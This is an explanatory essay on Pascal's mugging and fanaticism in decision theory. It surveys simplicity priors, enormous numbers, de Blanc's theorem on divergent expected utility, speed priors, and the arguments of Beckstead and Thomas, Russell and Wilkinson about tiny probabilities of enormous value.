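# Enormous finite stakes and pivotal choices in expected-value reasoning

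## The question, and the numbers and terms it needs

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger makes an unsupported promise or threat about a vast but finite effect, and the rule of expected value seems to commit the listener to paying. Under this rule, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Few people object to using the rule to decide whether to insure a car. But when one outcome is so large that no plausible degree of doubt brings the product down to an ordinary size, a single far-fetched story outweighs everything else the person knows. Decision theorists disagree about whether finite stakes should ever dominate a decision in this way, and about whether anyone could have good reason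 to believe that so much depends on one choice.

### Two muggings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, someone demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. For the threat to be real, our world would have to be a computer simulation, and the mugger would need access to whatever is running it. The number 3^^^^3 is finite but far too large to write out in digits.

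Yudkowsky grants that such a story is much more complicated than the English sentence makes it sound, and so much less probable, but this hardly changes the result. If 3^^^^3 is multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, the product is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger, but admitted to having no satisfactory explanation why. A person can dismiss the mugger's claim as absurd, but a computer program that simply calculated expected values would have no instinct to do so, and tiny differences among tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

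Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) recast the case as a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and tries to bargain for his wallet. Pascal refuses the early offers. He puts the chance that the man would return with ten times the wallet's value at perhaps 1 in 1,000. So the mugger offers 2,000 times the value, and Pascal answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100.

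The mugger then says he has magical powers and offers happy life instead of money, in any finite quantity. Pascal puts the probability that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the probability that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the contents of the wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99.

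Pascal makes the decisive concession before the mugger names his final offer. He had resisted the offer of 20,000 livres by arguing that a promise becomes less credible as it grows. He abandons that defence when he assigns a single probability to every possible promise at once, and from then on the mugger can outweigh any doubt by adding zeros. Much of the later dispute is about whether a reasonable person's credence should keep falling as the promise grows, and whether it can fall fast enough to offset the larger payoff.

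### Expected value, utility and evidence

*Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, illustrates the rule with a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50. Declining is worth $0, so the rule favours taking the bet.

That sum counts every dollar as equally valuable, but people rarely value money that way. The calculation should instead use utility, a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose a first $100 is worth 10 units of utility to someone and a second $100 only 5. A certain $100 then has an expected utility of 10, while an even chance of $200 has 7.5, although the two are equal in expected dollars. Bostrom's Pascal can't use diminishing utility to avoid the argument's conclusion, because Bostrom stipulates that Pascal counts two happy days as exactly twice as good as one, and 2,000 as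 twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. Yudkowsky's threat relies on a similar assumption about lives.

The other half of the calculation is probability. A prior probability is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations, so each ticket's prior probability of winning is 1 in 131,115,985. A hypothetical box always beeps for the winning combination and has a one-in-four chance of beeping for a losing one. A beep is therefore four times as probable if the ticket is a winner as if it is a loser, and this ratio of 4 to 1 is called the likelihood ratio. One beep improves the ticket's odds of winning from 1:131,115,984 to 1:32,778,996.

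Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so it is convenient to measure evidence in bits, where each bit is a ratio of 2 to 1. A beep provides two bits. If fourteen boxes all beep for the same ticket, they provide 28 bits, or 268,435,456 to 1, and the ticket is then about twice as likely to win as to lose. Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable if it started out improbable enough. Ten beeps provide a ratio of about a million to one, but on average more than a hundred losing tickets would pass all ten boxes.

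Bits also measure the length of a description. The 2007 mugging uses a simplicity prior, a starting probability that halves with each extra bit it takes to describe a hypothesis. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe has a prior of about one in a million and needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. In the formal version, Solomonoff induction, the description is a computer program, and only the program's length lowers the prior, not the time or memory needed to run it. So if a short program describes something enormous, the hypothesis loses no probability because of that size.

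### Cosmically and mathematically large numbers

The carets in 3^^^^3 stand for upward arrows. Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, introduced the notation by extending a familiar pattern. Multiplication is repeated addition, and one arrow means repeated multiplication, which is an ordinary power. Two arrows mean repeated powers, three arrows mean repeated use of the double arrow, and so on, always working from the right:

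- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987

The order matters, since (3^3)^3 is only 19,683. The last line is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of three threes is about 7.6 trillion, and a tower of four is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number in Yudkowsky's threat has one more arrow, which makes it 3^^^(3^^^3).

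Physical quantities are tiny by comparison. Knuth imagines a cube 40 billion light years on each side, large enough to hold the known universe as estimated at the time, and fills it with cubes smaller than a proton. Fewer than 10^125 fit. The average number of attempts a monkey typing at random would need to produce *Hamlet* has about 40,000 zeros. Knuth concludes that the distinction between finite and infinite is less relevant than the one between realistic and unrealistic numbers.

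In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar distinction in a comment on a post about unbounded utilities by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Soares calls numbers like 10^100 cosmically large and numbers like 3^^^3 mathematically large. Cosmically large numbers are on the scale that physics suggests for the reachable universe. Soares uses 10^50 as a figure for the number of happy future people whose existence may depend on what people do now.

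The distinction matters because a hypothesis can be improbable enough to offset a cosmically large number. A hypothesis that takes 333 bits to describe has a simplicity prior of about 1 in 10^100, and a full specification of a wizard from outside the universe might well take more bits than that. But 3^^^3, which can be defined in a line or two, is so large that no specification of tolerable length makes a hypothesis improbable enough to offset it.

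Bostrom's figure of 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, is below even the cosmic range. His Pascal could have kept the wallet by lowering his credence to one in 10^19, which would hardly be dogmatic, since the mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension. The argument survives this reply only because the mugger can always promise more, and his promises have to become mathematically large before lowering one's credence begins to look hopeless.

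### Soares's question

The problem can arise without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson point out that there is some probability that a random person in a crowd, who has said nothing, would respond to the gift of a wallet by causing immense benefit or immense misery. Soares raises the problem without any stranger, asking why the possibility that the universe is mathematically large does not dominate our actions. Someone might propose that people should do whatever seems most likely to please the beings who run our simulation, if there are any, because such beings could bestow 3^^^3 happy lives. This argument is bad, but it does not seem bad enough to deserve a probability as low as 1 in 3^^^3, and at any much higher probability, those possible lives would still dominate the expected-value calculation.

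Soares is held back by something closer to a second question: how would a person learn that there may or may not be 3^^^3 happy people, with that person's own choice as the "fulcrum"? He finds that neither of two quicker answers is his reason. He is not certain that the universe is too small for that many people. He also doesn't rely on the idea that utility tops out at the cosmic scale, which may be correct but which he regards as a guess rather than something he understands.

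A more common word for such a choice is pivotal, meaning that the outcome at stake depends on it, given what everyone else does. A universe could contain 3^^^3 people but no choice that is pivotal for more than a few of them. Evidence that the universe is huge is therefore not by itself evidence that anything huge depends on five dollars. Soares also doubts that any given act is more likely than another to bring about the enormous good, unless there is a compelling account of how the universe came to be so large and how this person came to be pivotal in it.

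Christiano replied that many people already think 10^100 future lives may depend on present choices, and asked why whatever reasoning led them to that belief would not also lead to 3^^^3. Soares agreed that it would. He advised ignoring the 3^^^3 people until someone has the kind of grounds for believing in them that people now have for believing in 10^50.

### The difference from Pascal's wager

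The mugging takes its name from Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument. Pascal reasoned that salvation is infinitely valuable, and that any positive probability of God's existence, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite. He concluded that anyone who does not rule God out completely should wager for God, whether that means believing or living as a believer would.

Several objections that Hájek and Jackson discuss depend on the prize being infinite. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering outright to either plan. Infinite prizes also conflict with continuity, an axiom of standard utility theory. If someone prefers salvation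 to $1 and $1 to nothing, the axiom requires some gamble between salvation and nothing that is exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation has infinite value, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation, however slim, is worth more than the dollar.

A finite prize avoids both difficulties. For someone who values lives in proportion to their number, a 50% chance of saving 3^^^3 people is worth half as much as a certainty, and some far smaller chance is worth exactly a dollar. In Bostrom's story, Pascal raises his doubts about infinity just before he pays, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Pascal's wager may not need an infinite prize either. Hájek and Jackson observe that its human audience is finite, so some reader has the smallest positive credence in God, and a prize large enough for that reader is large enough for all the rest. If that credence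 is one in a trillion, a prize worth two trillion times what the reader gives up by wagering is large enough.

Another common reply to the wager is that rival gods offer opposite rewards, so the infinities cancel. *Pascal's Mugging* treats cancellation as much harder with finite numbers. Unless the probabilities on the two sides match exactly, the difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, still determines which choice has the higher expected value. Soares suspects that the long argument over whether utility can be unbounded is mostly a proxy for whether it can be mathematically large.

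### High stakes and low credence

An argument is not a mugging just because it contains a large number. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, describes how the confusion arises in discussions of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Someone mentions a possible thousand years of extra life, and a listener says that this sounds like Pascal's wager, then infers from the label that the probability must be tiny. Yudkowsky argues that the original wager fails because its probability is minute and the opposite payoff has an equally minute probability, not because the prize is large.

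By 2013 he was making the same complaint about a term he had coined himself. People had begun to say "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not its probability was low. He wrote that this was enough to make him regret inventing the term.

Ordinary safety work shows that a probability can be small without being absurdly small. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes one in a million as a conservative line and holds that risks at or above it raise no special problem. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, and nobody thinks they have been fooled into it. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of a strike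 is around 10^-6 to 10^-7 per century.

In a reply to the post, a reader adds that if good astronomical statistics put the chance of averting extinction through a new tracking programme at one in a trillion, people should take that figure at face value, because a well-understood model supports it. A figure that someone has more or less made up, however, could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This seems to explain what is odd about the alley, where Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion has no better support than a figure a million times smaller.

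Cosmically large stakes can still feature in a mugging if the credence is low enough. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger exploits a descendant of Pascal who also maximises expected utility, by drawing on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Balfour calls this a "high value, low credence mugging". The low credence is essential, because if the chance of disaster were one in ten, the same stakes would make an ordinary argument for precautions.

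### Two families of answer

Those who refuse to pay have given two broad kinds of reason. Some change how value and risk are weighed. They may hold that utility is bounded, so that 3^^^3 lives cannot be enormously better than some smaller number, or that a rational person may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Others keep the expected-value rule but change what people should believe about their own position. They may lower the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how many people it would let one person affect, take into account the many people who would have similar evidence of being pivotal but be mistaken, or deny that paying is more likely to save the 3^^^3 people than refusing is. Other philosophers find the drawbacks of all these responses too serious, and accept that a tiny chance of enough value should sometimes decide what to do.

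An imaginary lottery separates the two kinds of reason for refusing. Suppose everyone knows that a five-dollar ticket gives a one in 10^30 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives. Because that chance is known, a general distrust of claims to great influence gives no reason to keep the money. Anyone who still declines must be weighing value or risk differently. Someone who would buy the ticket can still consistently refuse the man in the alley, because he has given no good reason to think that 3^^^3 lives depend on five dollars.

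## How stakes can grow faster than probabilities shrink

A few extra bits of description can enlarge what a story describes by a far greater factor than they reduce its probability. A simplicity prior may therefore not be enough to dismiss the story told by the man in the alley, even though every hundred bits of description lower a story's probability by a factor of about 10^30.

### Short descriptions of large numbers

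In 2013 Yudkowsky worked through the problem with smaller numbers than in his original threat. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100. If a full account of his powers and motives takes 332 bits, the offer is worth about one life in expectation. If it takes 352 bits, the offer is worth about a millionth of a life. Yudkowsky thought the account would take more than 332 bits, so an offer of a googol lives poses no great difficulty.

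Now the mugger offers a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. Anyone who can define a googol needs only a few more bits to define a googolplex. But for the story to be improbable enough to offset that payoff, it would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, which is more than 10^20 bits for every atom in the observable universe.

| Lives or days at stake | Bits of description needed to offset them |
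|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 |
| A googol | 332 |
| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3^^^3 | More than a tower of threes one storey shorter than 3^^^3 |

The first row is the offer in Bostrom's dialogue. Yudkowsky thought that version missed the problem, because he would readily put the chance that a random stranger runs the Matrix below one in 10^18. The simplicity penalty is exponential in the length of the description, so a number has to involve at least two exponentiations to exceed it.

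If the only way to specify a number were to write out its digits, the penalty would grow in proportion to the number. Writing a number N in binary takes about log2 N bits, and that many bits lower the prior by a factor of about N. But some numbers can be produced by a program much shorter than their digits, and the penalty for these is far smaller than the number itself.

Such programs can be very short. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of simple rules, and the busy beaver number BB(n) is the most steps any n-rule machine can take before halting. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) gives the first five values as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Nobody knows the sixth, but in June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a six-rule machine that halts after more than 2^^^5 steps, which is far more than 3^^^3.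 *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) gives a later, higher record of 2^^(2^^(2^^10)).

Tromp's encoding of these machines takes 50 bits for five rules and 60 for six. At 50 bits, the prior is about one in 10^15, a penalty that far outweighs the running time of 47 million steps. Adding a sixth rule lowers the prior by a factor of 1,024, but the running time rises from 47 million steps to more than 3^^^3.

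Short programs in some other languages can output even larger numbers. In the lambda calculus, which builds everything out of functions and has no built-in arithmetic, Tromp proves that a 49-bit program outputs more than Graham's number. Graham's number is the 64th term of a sequence that starts with 3^^^^3, the number of people in Yudkowsky's threat. Each later term is two threes with arrows between them, and the number of arrows is the previous term.

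### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky mentions in *Pascal’s Mugging* that he had talked over a variant of the problem in 2006 with, among others, the mathematician Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, gave it a precise form. An agent faces an unknown environment, which de Blanc models as a function: the agent puts in a whole number, standing for an action, and gets back a whole number, standing for what happens. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and seen the results. The theorem has three conditions:

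- Every computable function that fits the results so far has a positive probability.
- Some computable rule takes a program's place in a numbered list of all programs and gives a positive floor under the probability of the corresponding hypothesis.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. A computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

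The proof depends on a function B that is related to the busy beaver numbers. For an untried input k, B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives, ignoring programs that never halt. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, de Blanc then constructs a companion hypothesis that reproduces all the results seen so far and, for input k, returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output.

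Because the construction is mechanical, we can also compute a lower bound on each companion's probability. One divided by that bound is a computable function too, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, some companion's utility is at least one divided by its probability, so the product of the two is at least 1. A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge.

The first condition is broad enough to require a nonzero probability for the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one particular future date, because nothing observed so far rules that out. An agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving such hypotheses zero probability, but would then need a principled way to decide which ones to exclude.

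The second condition is easy to satisfy, and a harsher penalty on complexity does not avoid the result. Suppose the prior halves with each place in the list of programs rather than with each bit. A 20-bit program comes roughly a million places down the list, so its prior is about 2^-1,000,000, and the theorem still applies. It would apply even if the nth program had a prior proportional to 1/(3^^^n), because that is also a computable floor.

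The floor cannot depend on the stakes, because no general method can determine whether a program will halt. A computable rule therefore has to set the floor without information about whether the program will produce any output or how large that output would be. A prior that lowered each hypothesis's probability as its actual utility increased could make the sum converge, but it would have no computable floor.

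*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If utility has no upper limit, in a suitably computable sense, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

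De Blanc calls bounded utility perhaps the simplest solution, but the agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or care about something other than its own perceptions. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about its perceptions, which he admits is philosophically questionable, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. Without that assumption the theorem no longer applies, although a similar argument might.

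Utility could also be uncomputable. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but it grows slowly enough for expected utility to be finite under a prior that halves with each place in the list.

A later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also restricts what such agents can value. It generalises AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with maximising expected reward, so that the agent can pursue many other goals. The utility function must be continuous, because for some utility functions no policy is best.

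### A finite list has the same problem

Even if someone considers only finitely many hypotheses, the largest stakes can still dominate. Suppose they consider only hypotheses that take 400 bits or fewer to describe. Every option now has a definite expected utility, and de Blanc's theorem no longer applies. But if the mugger's story takes 332 bits without its number, adding a 49-bit program for a number larger than Graham's brings it to 381 bits, which gives it a prior of about 10^-115. Multiplied by that number of lives, this story, or another with still larger stakes, outweighs all the other hypotheses combined.

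Moving the cutoff doesn't help. A cutoff of 420 bits admits a hypothesis with far larger stakes, which may favour a different action. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that tiny probabilities of affecting 3^^4 people would determine every decision, and that even tinier probabilities of affecting 3^^5 people would outweigh those.

The same prior works well for prediction. To forecast rain, one averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. No hypothesis can give rain a probability above 1 or below 0, so one with a weight of 10^-115 can move the forecast by at most 10^-115. Utilities have no such limit unless someone imposes one. The mugger's story can therefore have a negligible effect on all of a person's predictions and still determine which action has the highest expected utility.

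### Uncertainty about the size of the world

The 2022 exchange between Christiano and Soares raises the question of whether anyone's real beliefs have this structure. Christiano compares such beliefs to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins a prize that doubles with every toss. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite.

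Christiano thinks stakes already grow faster than probabilities shrink in our uncertainty about how many happy people exist. Some universes with 3^^^3 people seem to him only about 2^1000 (roughly 10^301) times less likely than our own, and dividing 3^^^3 by that factor makes no visible difference to its size. He might be wrong about the figure, but he would be very surprised if every reasonable person had to give those universes a probability of at most 1 in 3^^^3. He has never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be perfectly confident the world isn't gigantic, though some people argue that we should be confident it is.

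This claim is about population, not about how much depends on any one choice. Still, it makes the problem harder to dismiss as something that only arises in silly stories about muggers, because belief in a very large universe can come from taking simple physical laws seriously, and 2^1000 allows for an enormous amount of doubt.

Another participant in the discussion saw no need for utility to have a ceiling. In this view, the usual problems come from utilities that are not integrable, meaning the sum of probability times utility fails to converge. If extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are improbable enough, the sum converges even though utility is unbounded. Suppose outcome n has utility 2^n. If its probability is 1/2^n, each outcome adds 1 and the sum grows without limit. If its probability is 2/3^n, each contribution is a third smaller than the one before, and the total is 4.

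New evidence doesn't make a finite total infinite, because it can raise probabilities only by a limited factor. Learning something that had a one in 1,000 chance of being true, for example, can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1,000.

It is hard to find a reasonable set of beliefs with this property. De Blanc's theorem shows that the simplicity prior lacks it for any unbounded computable utility, and a shorter argument in the same discussion shows why. A simple program can generate its own St Petersburg game by picking a target utility at random, with the right odds, and then searching through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. Because the program is short, a simplicity prior must assign it a non-negligible probability.

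Convergence also requires the kind of confidence that Christiano finds implausible. If value is proportional to population, the sum converges only if the probability of a population of N falls faster than 1/N. A probability of 1 in 2^1000 for 3^^^3 people is too high to fit this requirement, unless populations beyond some size are much less likely. Even a convergent sum can allow Pascal's mugging. If someone gives 3^^^3 lives a probability of 10^-1000 and rules out anything larger, the expected value is finite, but that single possibility still dominates it.

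Soares conceded that Christiano's comparison had shifted his view a little, but it did not persuade him. If a casino offered the St Petersburg game, he would expect it to run out of money. If someone then told him that the world really could keep providing the payoffs, he would be suspicious, perhaps because nobody is ever physically able to keep doubling the good they can do. This is a reason to think the extreme outcomes improbable, but it doesn't establish how improbable they are. Leverage penalties try to provide a rule for this by lowering a hypothesis's probability according to how many people it would let one person affect.

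### Penalties for computing cost

Another proposal is to penalise a hypothesis for the time or memory it would take to compute, as well as for the length of its program. A 49-bit program may output a number larger than Graham's number, but only after an immense number of steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a prior of this kind, the speed prior, for reasons unconnected with mugging. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he assumes that some process is computing our universe and argues that a "Great Programmer" with limited resources would be less likely to run a computation the more resources it needed. *The New AI* turns this into a postulate that all the things no method can compute within time t have a combined prior probability at most inversely proportional to t.

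The postulate solves the problem of a single mugger. Simulating 3^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^3 steps, so the probability is at most some constant divided by 3^^^3. The expected number of people is therefore at most that constant, however large a number the mugger names.

However, a penalty that is only inversely proportional to time does not guarantee a finite total. *The New AI* infers that the chance of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n. If the chance equals that limit for every n, and value is proportional to duration, each doubling adds the same amount to the expected value. The total then grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game, and only a steeper penalty would make it finite.

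In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky had considered penalising explanations that require more computation. He called this "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether such explanations really are less likely. If they are, the galaxies might be tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies, and there might be no real quantum physics, only a rough simulation of one person's mind.

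Suppose computing the galaxies in full takes 10^20 times as many steps as computing only the Earth and the light that reaches its telescopes. Weighting hypotheses in inverse proportion to running time then favours a fake sky by 10^20 to 1, or about 66 bits. A simplicity prior favours the real galaxies, because the laws that produce the Earth also produce them, whereas a fake sky needs extra instructions. But if those instructions take fewer than 66 bits, the running-time penalty outweighs that advantage and the fake sky comes out as more probable. Astronomers can't correct the mistake with more observations, because both hypotheses predict the same light.

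Mathematical results about speed priors do not answer this objection. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved that a variant of Schmidhuber's prior can successfully predict sequences whose underlying probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. But the prior's success in worlds that are quick to compute gives us no reason to think that ours is one of them.

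*The New AI* draws testable conclusions from the speed prior, including that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take exponentially growing resources. A large quantum computer that worked as designed would therefore count against the prior. Someone who adopts the prior only to avoid paying Pascal's mugger also commits to this prediction about physics.

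## Arguments for letting tiny chances of enormous value decide

Changing the prior makes no difference when the odds are already known, as with the five-dollar ticket that has a one in 10^30 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved will buy it. Some philosophers argue that people who reject the expected-value rule should buy it too, because every way of refusing commits them to something harder to believe than that they should buy the ticket.

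### What fanaticism claims

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) defines fanaticism as the thesis that, for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure. The definition fixes x and p first, then requires only that some y be large enough. So fanaticism does not by itself imply that Bostrom's Pascal should hand over his wallet, since a fanatic's credence in the mugger's promises might fall as fast as the promises grow.

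The thesis also has a negative version, in which a sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some large enough loss. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on this version because he threatens a loss rather than promising a gain. Russell finds it natural to accept both versions or neither, though they are not logically equivalent.

Fanaticism combines a claim about how good outcomes can be with a claim about how to weigh risk. Russell illustrates this with an argument Bostrom gave in 2003. By Bostrom's most conservative estimate, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Accepting this requires believing both that the future at stake is valuable enough and that so small a chance of securing it can justify so large a sacrifice. Someone could reject the first claim by holding that value has a ceiling, or accept it and still deny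 that the chance is worth 100,000 lives. The two claims are not always easy to separate, because some theories measure how much better one outcome is than another by the risks worth taking to get it.

If each life counts equally, the expected-value rule implies fanaticism. Under the rule, a one in 10^30 chance of saving more than 10^30 lives is better than saving one life for certain. But many people see this as a reason to reject the rule, so a defence of fanaticism needs premises that they accept.

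### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin with a dying person to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with probability 0.999^50,000, or about 1.9 × 10^-22, and dies that night.

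Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so no single trade looks like a mistake. The chance of any extra life falls below one half only after 693 trades. The argument that the last ticket is better than the first needs only two premises.

The first premise is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it denies this. On a timid theory, however strictly one defines "slight", there is some prize x and some pair of nearly equal probabilities for which no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than x at the higher one.

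The second premise, transitivity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Transitivity links the trades into a single comparison, and enough small drops in probability lead from certainty to any chance above zero. The conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is essentially fanaticism.

Under the first premise, someone can't avoid going below a limit, such as one in 1,000, by accepting smaller and smaller drops as the probability approaches it, because the premise applies at the limit too. One slight drop takes the probability from just above the limit to the limit itself, and another takes it below.

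Any theory that ranks gambles must therefore be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options "deeply unpalatable" and do not choose one. Their chain of gambles is harder to reject than older chains that trade the quality of a life against its length. A critic of the older chains can say that a very dull life differs in kind from a good one, but probability has no natural boundary between high and low that would support a similar reply.

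A person might reasonably care little about the difference between 10^40 and 10^41 extra years of life, so timidity may seem tolerable when the prize is years for oneself. Tomi Francis's plain-language *Summary* of the paper changes the prize to other people's lives. Each new ticket then saves ten times as many people at a slightly lower probability, and turning it down because of the small drop in probability is much harder to defend.

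### Refusing somewhere along the way

Yudkowsky had described a similar chain in 2009, in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory. Dai pointed out that someone whose utility for lifespan has no upper limit must be willing to give up an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. Dai meant this as a reason to reject unbounded utility. Yudkowsky noticed that a series of attractive steps leads to the same gamble, so anyone who accepts each step but rejects the final gamble has inconsistent preferences.

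In the post, a person has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, a being called Omega will reduce the 80% chance by one part in a million and lengthen the life from N years to 10^N years. Further offers of this kind are free. After the person accepts about 2.3 billion offers, the chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000, and the promised lifespan in years is an exponential tower of more than two billion tens. Omega then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and the person accepts, having spent two cents to return to where they started.

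The two cents are an example of what someone can lose by giving up transitivity. Someone who prefers each new gamble to the one before, but prefers the first to the final one, will keep paying to trade through the same gambles. To avoid this, they have to refuse a particular step. One commenter on the post recommended refusing an arbitrary one, arguing that human motivations don't make global sense anyway. This stops the losses, but it is timidity, since the person turns down an exponentially longer life to avoid a one-in-a-million cut in their chance of getting it.

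The wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, suggests escaping the dilemma by either bounding utility or giving up expected-utility maximisation. Beckstead and Thomas's argument shows that giving up expected-utility maximisation is not enough by itself. Their argument doesn't assume expected utility, so any replacement rule must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

They also argue that timidity has consequences well beyond the refused trade. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people. It seems a clear improvement to change the prize so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people otherwise. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 people, and the remaining 1 in 100 winning tickets save nobody.

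A timid theory may imply that saving any number of lives with probability 0.099 is no better than saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. If so, then at some step between these two gambles it must also imply that no increase in the number of lives saved in the more likely case can make up for saving one fewer life in a case that is 99 times less likely.

In *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson argues that refusing to let tiny chances of enormous value decide can make our choices depend on the scale of the stakes. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a million is better than saving ten lives for sure, but that some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for sure. Then multiplying the lives saved in both options by ten, with the odds unchanged, turns the gamble from the better option into the worse one. This is odd if each life counts the same however many there are.

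Alternatively, perhaps no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure good. Then there are two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher. A bounded utility function has the first problem, and Wilkinson's argument will not persuade someone who already doubts that value adds up without limit. But it does show that a person who counts lives equally cannot refuse long shots without departing from that starting point in some further way.

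### Lives in a distant galaxy

Timid theories also make present choices depend on what happens in places that nobody here can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives if an event with probability p happens, and none otherwise. Someone on Earth must choose between two projects. The small project creates n lives if a different event, with probability q, happens. The large project creates N lives if the first event happens.

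| Number of happy lives | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | n | 0 |
| Large project | N | 0 | 0 |
| Far galaxy and small project | n | n | 0 |
| Far galaxy and large project | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. The large project then offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability, so it is plainly better if the far galaxy is empty. But with the far galaxy included, the small project gives a total of n lives with probability p + q, and the large one gives n + N lives with the very slightly lower probability p. In some cases, a timid theory implies that such a trade is not an improvement, however large N is, and therefore that the large project is not better.

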